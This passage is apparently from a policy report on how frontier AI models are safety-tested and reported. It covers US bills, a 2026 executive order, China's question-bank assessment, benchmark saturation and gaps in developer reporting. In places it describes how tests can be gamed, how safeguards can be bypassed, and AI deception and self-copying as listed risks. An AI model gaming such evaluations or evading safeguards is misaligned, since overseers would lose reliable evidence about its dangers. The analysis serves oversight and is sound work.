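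The bill would require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new model, including every assessment of catastrophic risk it carried out under its framework and the results. It defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers could redact trade secrets and security details, but they would have to justify each redaction and send the government a full copy.

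Large developers would also pay for an annual audit. The auditor could hold no financial interest in the developer, and the fee could not depend on the findings. But the auditor would check only whether the company had followed its own framework. For example, a framework might require extra protection only for models that can design a new pathogen without help. The company could then release a slightly less capable model without that protection and pass its audit, even if most biologists thought the threshold was far too high.

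The bill would deal with this problem only for very large developers, which would have to hire an "independent verification organisation" (IVO) licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO would judge whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards were good enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A test score alone cannot settle that, because people disagree about the benefits as well as the risks.

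The bill lets the IVOs choose the tests. Each applicant for a licence would submit a plan with its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods, and explain how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding the plan adequate, and would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the methods obsolete. This avoids writing into law a test that will soon be outdated. But two IVOs might use different tests, so "verified" could mean different things for different companies.

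Some of the details would help with the distrust Chowdhury expressed. An IVO would see unredacted records and have to describe any limits on its access. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the government's copy first. METR's arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave those companies more say over what METR published than a developer would have over an IVO's reports.

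The developer would still choose which licensed organisation to hire, much as employers in New York City choose the auditors of their hiring software, so an IVO known for strictness might lose clients. The bill's main safeguard is that an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its recommended fix. But this penalty depends on somebody discovering the failure, and catastrophes are rare enough that a careless IVO could go years without one.

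The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. Whether outsiders would gain depends partly on the company's size. The largest developers would face more checking than under SB 53, while smaller ones might escape stricter duties that a state would otherwise have added.

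### Testing by the federal government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens with a promise not to burden the industry with regulation, but it also gives security agencies a part in testing. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Treasury had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, working with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. The process also sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

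Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says some industry officials wanted 14 days. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary in form but as this administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

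The order therefore provides for common tests, but the government keeps them secret. Secrecy makes it harder for a company to train a model for the test, and a published benchmark of cyberattacks could help attackers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging the test. In September, Scripps News carried a CNN report that the White House had published neither the criteria for covered models nor the review process. The public would learn from a pass only that some officials had looked at the model and, presumably, had not been concerned enough to stop the company from going ahead.

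A second voluntary agreement followed on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The commitments are about process and nobody can enforce them in court, but they could still be useful if a company's auditor published something critical.

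Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who thinks voluntary testing is not enough, introduced the American AI Security Act with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA their most powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

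Under this bill, a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. That clause protects companies from endless delay, but it also means an understaffed agency would let models through without judging them.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but cannot replace government review, because they lack the capacity and security clearances. He is probably right about some weapons tests. A civilian evaluator may not know which step of a weapons programme is hardest, and the officials who know can't tell a reporter or publish it in a system card. His argument is weaker for other safety claims, such as whether a model lies about finished work, because testing them requires no secret knowledge.

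Government review also persuades people only if they trust the government and can see some of the evidence. AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview convinced readers like Willison partly because the institute published its methods, its scores and the limits of its simulations. A secret NSA finding would reassure officials cleared to read it, but perhaps no one else.

### China's question banks

China's rules specify much more about the test itself. Its Interim Measures on generative AI require a security assessment from some providers. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, says that the standard for this assessment is set out in TC260-003, a technical document from the national committee on cybersecurity standards (TC260). TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) tells providers to assess themselves and submit the report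 when they file their service with the authorities.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard known as GB/T 45654-2025, covers the same subjects and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it has force mainly because it is used in filing and official evaluation. The main text sets a pass rate of 90%, and an appendix of reference methods gives the other pass rates and the sizes of the question banks.

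Both documents list 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight risks concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, promotion of terrorism, and pornography.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender or age.
- Five concern commercial violations, including infringement of intellectual property.
- Seven concern other people's rights, including their privacy, reputation and physical or mental health.
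- Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers from services with stricter safety needs, such as medical information.

The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to bring out these risks, with at least 50 on each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider decides how to distribute the remaining 870. The provider should update the bank at least once a month.

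Testers then draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The 2024 document requires this result in three separate checks, by people, by keyword search and by a classifier. The 2025 appendix has two, one by people and one by technical means. The test applies to the model's original output before any filtering, so it is weak evidence of how the finished product behaves.

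A model could pass by refusing every question. To prevent this, the provider writes two further banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, covering the 17 political and discrimination risks. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, culture and national heroes. Testers sample at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

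| Part of the Chinese assessment | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for each check | At least 90% of answers free of risk |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | Not applicable | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
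| Training data, checked by technical means | Not applicable | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The 90% mark is an average over all the risks, so a model can pass while doing very badly on some of them. In a bank of 2,000 questions, the seven risks to other people's rights, which include harm to users' health, can account for as few as 140, or 7%. A model that gave harmful answers to all 140 and acceptable answers to everything else would score about 93%. The refusal test would not catch the problem because it covers only the first two groups of risks. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will not endanger users' health.

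The 31 risks also differ from those in most American system cards. The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help to make biological weapons, but it set no question bank or pass mark for these dangers. The 2025 standard drops the chapter with this warning. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET), which translated both documents, said a 2024 draft of the standard focused mainly on content the Communist Party finds objectionable. A high score may therefore be good evidence that a model obeys Chinese censorship without being good evidence that it cannot help with an attack.

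The provider can run the assessment itself or hire a third party. Under the 2024 document, three people must sign an in-house report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment, and the person in charge of its legal part. The report can conclude that the company only partly meets the requirements if it gives reasons and a plan. The signatures make someone answerable for a false report, but they don't prevent a company from using an easy question bank.

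Many of the companies that take the test also helped to write it. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted the 2025 standard, along with universities and state bodies. The standard suggests that companies can prepare by building a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model, and testing the model again. Its sections on training and testing do not require companies to keep these questions out of the final assessment. Training on known failures can make a model safer, but if the same questions appear in the assessment, a good score may show only that the model has learned those answers.

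The standard does not show how often companies do this. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials from China's internet regulator were also testing models with their own questions. An employee of one company said that the company had failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked its peers what to change, and passed after months of adjustment. Hidden official questions make it harder for a company to pass by having its model memorise its own question bank, but the company can still prepare by guessing what the officials want.

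China's system therefore fixes the specification for the test, but each company writes its own questions. Two companies can both report 95% after asking completely different questions. The specification does set a numerical minimum for the amount of testing, which neither SB 53 nor the EU's code does.

| Rule | Status | What it fixes | Who tests or checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet legal duties | Report headings, four risks and the process | Developer, with outside evaluators unless an exception applies |
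| California's SB 53 | In force | Mainly the duty to publish | Developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Mainly the duty to publish | Developer |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed in June 2026; voluntary for developers | Classified cyber tests | Government |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; unenforceable | Process | Company and an external auditor |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced in July 2026 | Publication and process | Developer and auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest companies |
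| American AI Security Act | Bill, introduced in November 2026 | Process and dangers to examine | NSA |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | In effect since November 2025 | Risks, amount of testing and pass marks | Provider or a third party; regulators can use it too |

### What a common test would add

AILuminate is a shared test in which the company being tested doesn't write the questions. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, released the first full version in December 2024. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, hate, child sexual exploitation and bad specialist advice. Developers can practise on 12,000 public prompts, while MLCommons keeps another 12,000 hidden for the official test.

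AILuminate then gives the model one of five grades. "Excellent" means fewer than 0.1% of its responses broke the rules. The middle grade, "good", means the model broke them about as often as a set of reference models did. A customer can therefore compare two chatbots directly, which the Chinese scores do not allow. But the test consists mainly of single prompts and ordinary harmful requests, so it cannot show whether a model could break into a company's network over several hours.

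Common tests would make results easier to compare and set a minimum for what developers test. If everybody has to take the same test and it covers child safety, a developer that has never thought about the subject can't leave it out. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that standardised evaluations would also let companies work across borders more cheaply, even if one country made them compulsory and another did not. The article also calls for room for different languages, cultures and uses, which any shared test will cover unevenly.

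For a sceptic, the best reason for a common test is that it leaves the developer less room to choose. For example, there might be five reasonable tests of the same danger, each passed by 95% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. For simplicity, this example assumes that the tests' results are independent. If the rules name one test in advance, a safe model is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2 times, as likely to pass as an unsafe one. A reader who was 50% confident that a model was safe should be about 76% confident after it passes.

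Now suppose the developer can run all five tests and publish only the best result. A safe model will almost certainly pass at least one. An unsafe model will do so with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.2, so the same reader should be only 55% confident that the model is safe. In both cases, the developer has published a true result from a respectable test. Real tests of the same danger would tend to agree, so the loss would be smaller, but letting the developer choose which result to publish can still remove much of a pass's value.

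The rule-maker could get this benefit without giving every company the same test, by requiring each company to name its test in advance or publish all the results. The FRONTIER Act's requirement to report each assessment made under a company's framework partly does this, but it might not cover an informal trial run that the company chose not to count.

### Who should write it?

Hassabis's proposed standards body would write common tests for the most capable models. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, says it would vet models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers under government supervision. According to Scripps News, Hassabis wants independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers to staff it.

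OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. There was little agreement beyond that. Scripps News reported that the talks would continue with or without the Trump administration, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had considered a similar regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the plan. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had discussed possible concrete standards with outside organisations and would share more in the following months.

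Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* quotes him as agreeing that AI needs guardrails, but he objects to who writes them, who gets to take part, and whose interests they protect.

Gomez has a good point, although he also has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with these companies and would have to follow their rules. The largest developers know what their own models do well, and they can afford tests that would strain a smaller company. They could choose an expensive test with a threshold that their models already meet, and sincerely believe they were being responsible. Many tested companies helped draft China's standard, which shows that this arrangement is plausible.

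The OECD.AI article predicts the opposite effect on competition, with standardised evaluations lowering the barriers for new companies. Either could happen, because a cheap public test that every country accepts would help a small developer, but one that requires months of specialist work would hurt it. Hassabis's plan to have industry pay for computing and staff might reduce the cost to small companies, but only if the large companies funding it didn't also control the tests.

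Government oversight and seats for smaller developers would address part of Gomez's complaint. Another option is to let several organisations write tests, as the FRONTIER Act would. That would make it harder for one group of companies to control the rules. But it would also lose much of the comparability that made a common test attractive, and again give developers some choice over who examines them.

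## Do standard reports tell outsiders what they need to know?

Laws such as SB 53 work only if a reader can tell from the published report whether the tests support the conclusion. Researchers who have graded the reports mostly find that developers publish scores but leave out much of what readers need to interpret them.

### What the biology results leave out

The most detailed grading of reports concerns chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting such tests after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM has 28 questions to ask of a report. Some are about the test, such as which threat it relates to, how many items it has and who graded the answers. Others are about how the model was tested, including its version, safeguards and elicitation. The rest ask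 for the score and its uncertainty, how people did on the same test, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. A developer may withhold dangerous details if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them in the report.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report separately, and all three then settled any disagreements. They counted 23 criteria, because some of the standard's 28 questions are alternatives to each other. For 16 criteria, at least one report gave the minimum information about at least one test, but only eight of those 16 ever earned full marks. No report met the other seven of the 23.

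The reporting on any single test was worse than that. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. For their best-documented tests, the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 and the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

None of the three reports included an example question. This matters most for private tests, such as the set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" in the Opus 4 report, because readers can't tell whether the questions require recalling facts or planning an attack. A test this small is also imprecise. If a model's true success rate were 50%, chance alone could move its score on 33 questions by up to about 17 percentage points either way.

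No report described in full how testers tried to elicit the model's best performance, so readers could not judge how close a score came to the model's real limit. None specified what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues also wanted to know what combination of results would have changed the overall verdict.

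Some omissions changed how the results looked. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which suggested no progress. It had used an easier format in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's developers later asked the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but only readers who knew the test well would have seen why this mattered.

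Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests, and its scores on the other three were plausibly within the margin of error of theirs. This comparison needs care, because the experts took a harder version of the VCT than Gemini did.

The study covers only three reports. Reed and colleagues chose companies that already published more than most, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse. The three researchers helped write STREAM and may be inclined to think its questions important, but they sent their assessments to the companies and invited objections. STREAM came out after the reports, so a low mark means that a report left out information, not that the company broke a promise to follow the standard.

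Developers have one good reason for leaving things out: details of a weapons test might help somebody build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed three tiers of disclosure for biological safety tests. Companies would publish their main findings, general methods and limitations. They would share full threat models and in-depth methods only within trusted networks, and specific vulnerabilities and private datasets only with an even smaller group. Under this scheme, most outside sceptics would never see some of the detail that STREAM asks for.

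In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research organisation Epoch AI looked at eight AI companies and found that the methods and results of their non-public tests were often very opaque. Epoch AI doubts that security explains all of this. It is probably right, since the number of questions, a confidence interval or the experts' average score would not help an attacker. Security is a more serious concern for elicitation methods and test questions, but a company could publish one redacted question and have an outside body check the rest.

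### Results before and after safeguards

The meaning of a score can depend on whether the safeguards were on during the test. Suppose one model would answer 60% of dangerous questions correctly with its safeguards off, but with them on it refuses 80% of the questions at random, so it scores 12%. A second model never refuses but can answer only 12% correctly, so it gets the same score. Someone who found a way past the safeguards would get correct answers to 60% of the questions from the first model, but still only 12% from the second.

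Testing models only without their safeguards hides a different problem. Two models might both score 60% in such a test, but with safeguards added, one might refuse almost every dangerous request while the other answers half of them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should report both results. They think the two results together should guide release roughly as follows.

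| | Reliably refuses dangerous requests | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe to release, even with the model's weights | May be safe now, but later models will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability found | Restricted online access may be safe, but releasing the weights is not | Hold the model back until the safeguards improve |

Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models from 2024, using 39 dangerous chemistry requests. GPT-4o complied with about half, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10% to 15%. GPT-4o and o1 scored similarly on knowledge of the subject, with 70% to 75% accuracy, so a report on ability alone would have made them look about equally dangerous. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability from milder multiple-choice questions. Their results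 illustrate the argument but are weak evidence about current models.

OpenAI's report on o1 gave safety results for the model both with and without safeguards, which was rare at the time. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without saying how often it still refused. DeepSeek's report on V3 contained no safety evaluation.

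Refusal rates matter even if a developer thinks it is enough to show that a model can't help to make a weapon. Bowen and colleagues argue that the rates show whether the safeguards will be ready for a more capable successor. More immediately, testers may have missed an ability that the model has, and the safeguards would then be the only protection left.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is much better than the 2024 reports because Anthropic promises to state throughout which of the two configurations it tested. The card's language is still confusing, though. The summary describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1, while the introduction says that it "has no safeguards". Yet when Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 as a software agent, it refused malicious requests at rates similar to other recent Claude models. The card also uses a third, "helpful-only"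 version. A reader who takes "no safeguards" to mean "never refuses" could underestimate what the model can do.

Companies' figures for the finished product are also hard to compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or to compare them across models. A low rate of successful attacks may reflect good safeguards or weak attackers.

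### How to read one score from a 2026 card

The VCT score for Claude Mythos 5.1, 0.58, shows how much context a reader needs. The table lists what Anthropic provides alongside it.

| What a reader needs | What the card gives |
|---|---|
| Human baseline | An experts' average of 0.221 |
| Threshold | A "notable" mark at the experts' average, but no VCT score that decides whether the model has crossed CB-1 |
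| Elicitation | An updated harness that supports the newer models' thinking and effort settings |
| Number of runs | An average over repeated trials |
| Uncertainty | Changes of 0.03 and 0.04 between harnesses on two earlier models, which Anthropic does not consider meaningful |
| Safeguards on or off | Off for several of the CB-1 scores, which come from an earlier helpful-only version |

The reader learns most from the expert baseline, because without it a score of 0.58 looks mediocre. The reader should still check that the experts answered in the same format and had reasonable time and tools, because the Gemini comparison shows how easily these conditions can differ.

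If a test has *n* independent questions and the model's score is *p*, the standard error from the choice of questions is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With, say, 300 questions, a score of 0.58 has a standard error of 0.028 and a 95% margin of about 0.06 either way. The lead over the experts is much too large to be luck, but the scores of 0.55 to 0.59 that Anthropic reports for recent models give a reader almost no evidence of which is best. Repeating the trials reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers, but not the error from having only one set of questions.

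Uncertainty matters more for the virology design task that the model passed by only 0.01, because a small change in grading could have reversed the result. Anthropic added protections, so it did not benefit from the doubt in this case.

A reader can fairly conclude that Mythos 5.1 knows more about troubleshooting virology experiments, as the VCT measures it, than the experts who took the test. Whether the model could help a novice make a weapon depends on how much of the difficulty lies in that kind of knowledge, and more detail about the VCT would not settle that.

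Poor elicitation would undermine Anthropic's claim that the model falls short of CB-2, but not the finding that it beat the experts. Readers should therefore expect more documentation when a developer says its model can't do something.

### Commitments that change between reports

To understand a card's claim that a model has not crossed a threshold, readers need the developer's safety framework, which defines the threshold and what happens when a model crosses it. These frameworks are often vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

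Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also avoided committing to major steps, such as pausing development, by using phrases like "may consider". Outsiders can't easily show that a company broke a promise worded this way.

AI companies may reasonably say that nuclear power had decades to develop its standards. Stelling and colleagues accept this, but they also calculated that a company adopting the best practices already in its rivals' frameworks would score 54%. Their grades measure written commitments, so a careless company with a long policy could outscore a careful one with a short policy.

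The frameworks also change, often without clear notice. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of the same 12 companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions. For each important change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn about it.

The eight revisions that came with such an account contained 392 important changes. The accounts left out 118 of them (30%) entirely. They described another 134 only in general terms, for example by saying that some requirements had become less prescriptive without saying which. If those count as undisclosed too, the share rises to 64%. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them.

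Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. On the stricter count, companies failed to disclose 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. Zhu does not conclude that anyone meant to hide the changes, since people who write changelogs may be more interested in what they have added.

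Google DeepMind, for example, removed the number and dates from its threshold for treating a model as dangerously speeding up AI research. It replaced "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and its announcement said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A later report could truthfully say that a model was below the threshold even if the old wording would have put it above.

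thezvi makes a similar complaint about the card for Claude Opus 4.8. He says that it describes the narrower threshold for novel weapons as a clarification, although Anthropic's own policy calls it a revision.

The exact percentages in *Silent Revision* are somewhat uncertain. A Claude model did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, and no other person coded the documents independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. The 64% figure depends heavily on that distinction. The 30% figure is more reliable, and the recoding still showed that most changes weakened commitments.

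Fixing this would take little work. SB 53 makes a company publish a justification when it materially changes its framework, and the EU's code asks for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Zhu would also require a list of every important change and its direction, or a marked-up copy of the old text. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions. It did not publish one for the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0, and its account of that revision left out 27 of 86 changes entirely. The company already lists small corrections to its system cards, including a switch to American spelling in the card on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

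### Who ran the test, and could anyone repeat it?

Chowdhury's complaint that companies grade themselves is about the people and incentives behind a test, which a technical checklist can miss. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report cover six subjects: who the evaluators were, what they tested, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The report would also justify its choices and state its assumptions and limitations.

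Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports released between October 2023 and February 2025, giving each item 0 for nothing, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on stating their limitations, at 1.30, and lowest on the subjects that matter most to a distrustful reader. Access and resources averaged 0.35, and the selection and payment of evaluators 0.15. Twelve reports gave some information on the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background.

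Readers could give a result less weight if they knew that the evaluator had ten days, could not test the model with its safeguards removed, and was paid by the developer. An audit card would make disclosures like METR's about its work on Opus 5.5 routine, though it would not remove a conflict of interest.

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, June 2026) presents a public tool for comparing results across many reports. The tool gathers results from developers, leaderboards and outside testers into one format. For each result, it shows whether the record contains the settings needed to repeat the test, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether other reports of the score differ. Anka Reuel, one of the lead authors, told NPR that the measurement of AI is "a mess".

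The tool covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun, such as the limit on the length of the model's answers. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups.

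Without the settings, nobody can tell whether two testers disagree about the model or ran different tests. Developers' records were the least complete. For 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers supplied none of the basic settings, while the outsiders supplied about 17%.

These figures describe public benchmarks in general, most of which are unrelated to weapons or loss of control. The tool also records only what it can collect, so a setting missing from its record may exist elsewhere. Ghosh and colleagues allow for a link to a plan recorded before the test, but none of the 635 benchmarks in the collection had such a link.

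### Would a standard form help?

The best argument for a standard form is that it makes omissions easy to see. In an ordinary report, a reader who doesn't know that experts have taken the VCT won't notice that their score is missing. An empty box labelled "human baseline" would make the omission obvious. A form would also encourage companies to match one another, since at least one of the three reports Reed and colleagues read already included most of what they were looking for.

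A long report doesn't necessarily give outsiders the information they need. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is about 210 pages long, with 16 pages on chemical and biological evaluations, 27 on the model's welfare and 40 on its general capabilities. The other subjects may deserve the space, but a reader worried about weapons learns nothing about them from the total page count. A missing number, even an important one, is also harder to notice in a long card.

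The best argument against a standard reporting form is that a company can complete it without supporting its own conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues say explicitly that STREAM grades the reporting, not the test. Under the scoring for audit cards, a company that reported having no review and explained why would get full marks for that item. Anthropic's DNA-screening test could have scored well on either form, although the company no longer trusts the test.

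Some published disclosures fill in a box without giving outsiders the information they need. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded a "yes" for Anthropic's disclosure on cybersecurity. The entry describes 23 private hacking challenges and simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers, but it notes that the company's policy had no formal threshold for cyber risk. No score could therefore have triggered a commitment, however well Anthropic described the tests. Anthropic (2026) also publishes a short summary table for each model. In the table for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the entry for benchmarked capabilities just refers readers to the full card. That is reasonable in a summary, but it would also satisfy a law that required only a completed table.

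Still, a standard reporting form can help readers tell good tests from bad ones. Suppose safe models pass a test 95% of the time, while unsafe models pass 10% of the time if the test is strong and 80% if it is weak. To a reader who thinks the test is equally likely to be strong or weak, unsafe models would pass 45% of the time on average. A pass is then about 2.1 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, which raises the reader's confidence that the model is safe from 50% to 68%. The same pass would raise it to 90% if the form showed that the test was strong, but only to 54% if it showed that the test was weak.

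Developers therefore gain from filling in the form if their test is strong and from leaving parts of it blank if the test is weak. Readers who understand this should count a blank against the developer, which gives developers with middling tests a reason to fill in the form too. The effect is weaker if a blank can have an innocent explanation, such as a real security risk or a rushed release. STREAM's rule on outside attestation helps because a company with a good reason to withhold information can have an outsider confirm it.

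## What happens when models reach the top of a fixed test?

A well-designed test with complete documentation can still stop being useful, because models improve while its questions stay the same. At first, most models fail most questions, and a better model gets a clearly higher score. Later, the best models all score near the top, and the gaps between them are no larger than chance would produce. Eventually a model gets almost everything right, and its successor can't score much higher even if it is far more capable.

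When models reach the top of a fixed test, it becomes harder to tell which is best. The problem is more serious for safety, because the inability argument, which holds that a model is safe if it lacks dangerous skills, depends on models failing. Somebody who can't jump over a one-metre bar can't jump over a two-metre one, but somebody who clears one metre every time might have a limit of 1.1 metres or of two. Similarly, a model that fails basic virology questions is unlikely to guide anyone through making a weapon. If it answers all of them, the test can neither rule out that danger nor show how great it is.

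### Measuring saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone can expect. They measure the bunching with an index based on the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

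The index is near 1 when the top five scores could differ by chance alone and near 0 when they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, rather than the number itself, to stop very large tests from dominating. Of 60 text-based tests, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they count as high. The share with a high index was 43% among tests less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant.

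The scores on OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, show why the index can't settle the safety question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the top five models listed score between 93.7% and 96.0%, which gives an index of about 0.93. On 41 private problems from FrontierMath Tier 4, a research-level mathematics test, the top five score between 73.2% and 97.6%, which gives an index of only about 0.18.

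FrontierMath Tier 4 therefore still separates these five models. But Astra scored 97.6%, missing only one of 41 problems, so the test has almost no room to measure a more capable successor. A developer deciding whether to release that successor would learn very little from the test.

### The weakening of the inability argument

Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, written around the start of 2025, says that Anthropic and OpenAI both once used GPQA to judge biological risk. OpenAI also used LAB-Bench, a July 2024 set of tests on practical biology research. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts achieved with internet access.

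Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that developers were implicitly relying on low scores like these to justify their releases. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He was largely right about the first danger levels developers had defined. Anthropic now treats its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities, and OpenAI says Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

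OpenAI recruited experts with doctorates who scored 69.7% on GPQA Diamond, while every model in the Astra table with a GPQA score is above 92%. OpenAI now lists the test under "Academic" results. A score of 96% is evidence of scientific knowledge, so GPQA can no longer support the argument that such a model knows too little to be dangerous.

Developers still use the inability argument at higher thresholds, as Anthropic does for CB-2. The argument is now harder to check because readers have to trust specialists' judgement instead of looking at a failing test score.

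In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, called for proposals for tests that could "rule in" risks as well as rule them out. Strong performance on such a test would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm, so the test would be informative even if models reached the top score. The tasks would have to challenge world-class experts, take days or more, and include the hardest steps on the way to a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy named FrontierMath as an example of a sufficiently challenging test, though not as a test of dangerous abilities.

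### FrontierMath Tier 4 in fourteen months

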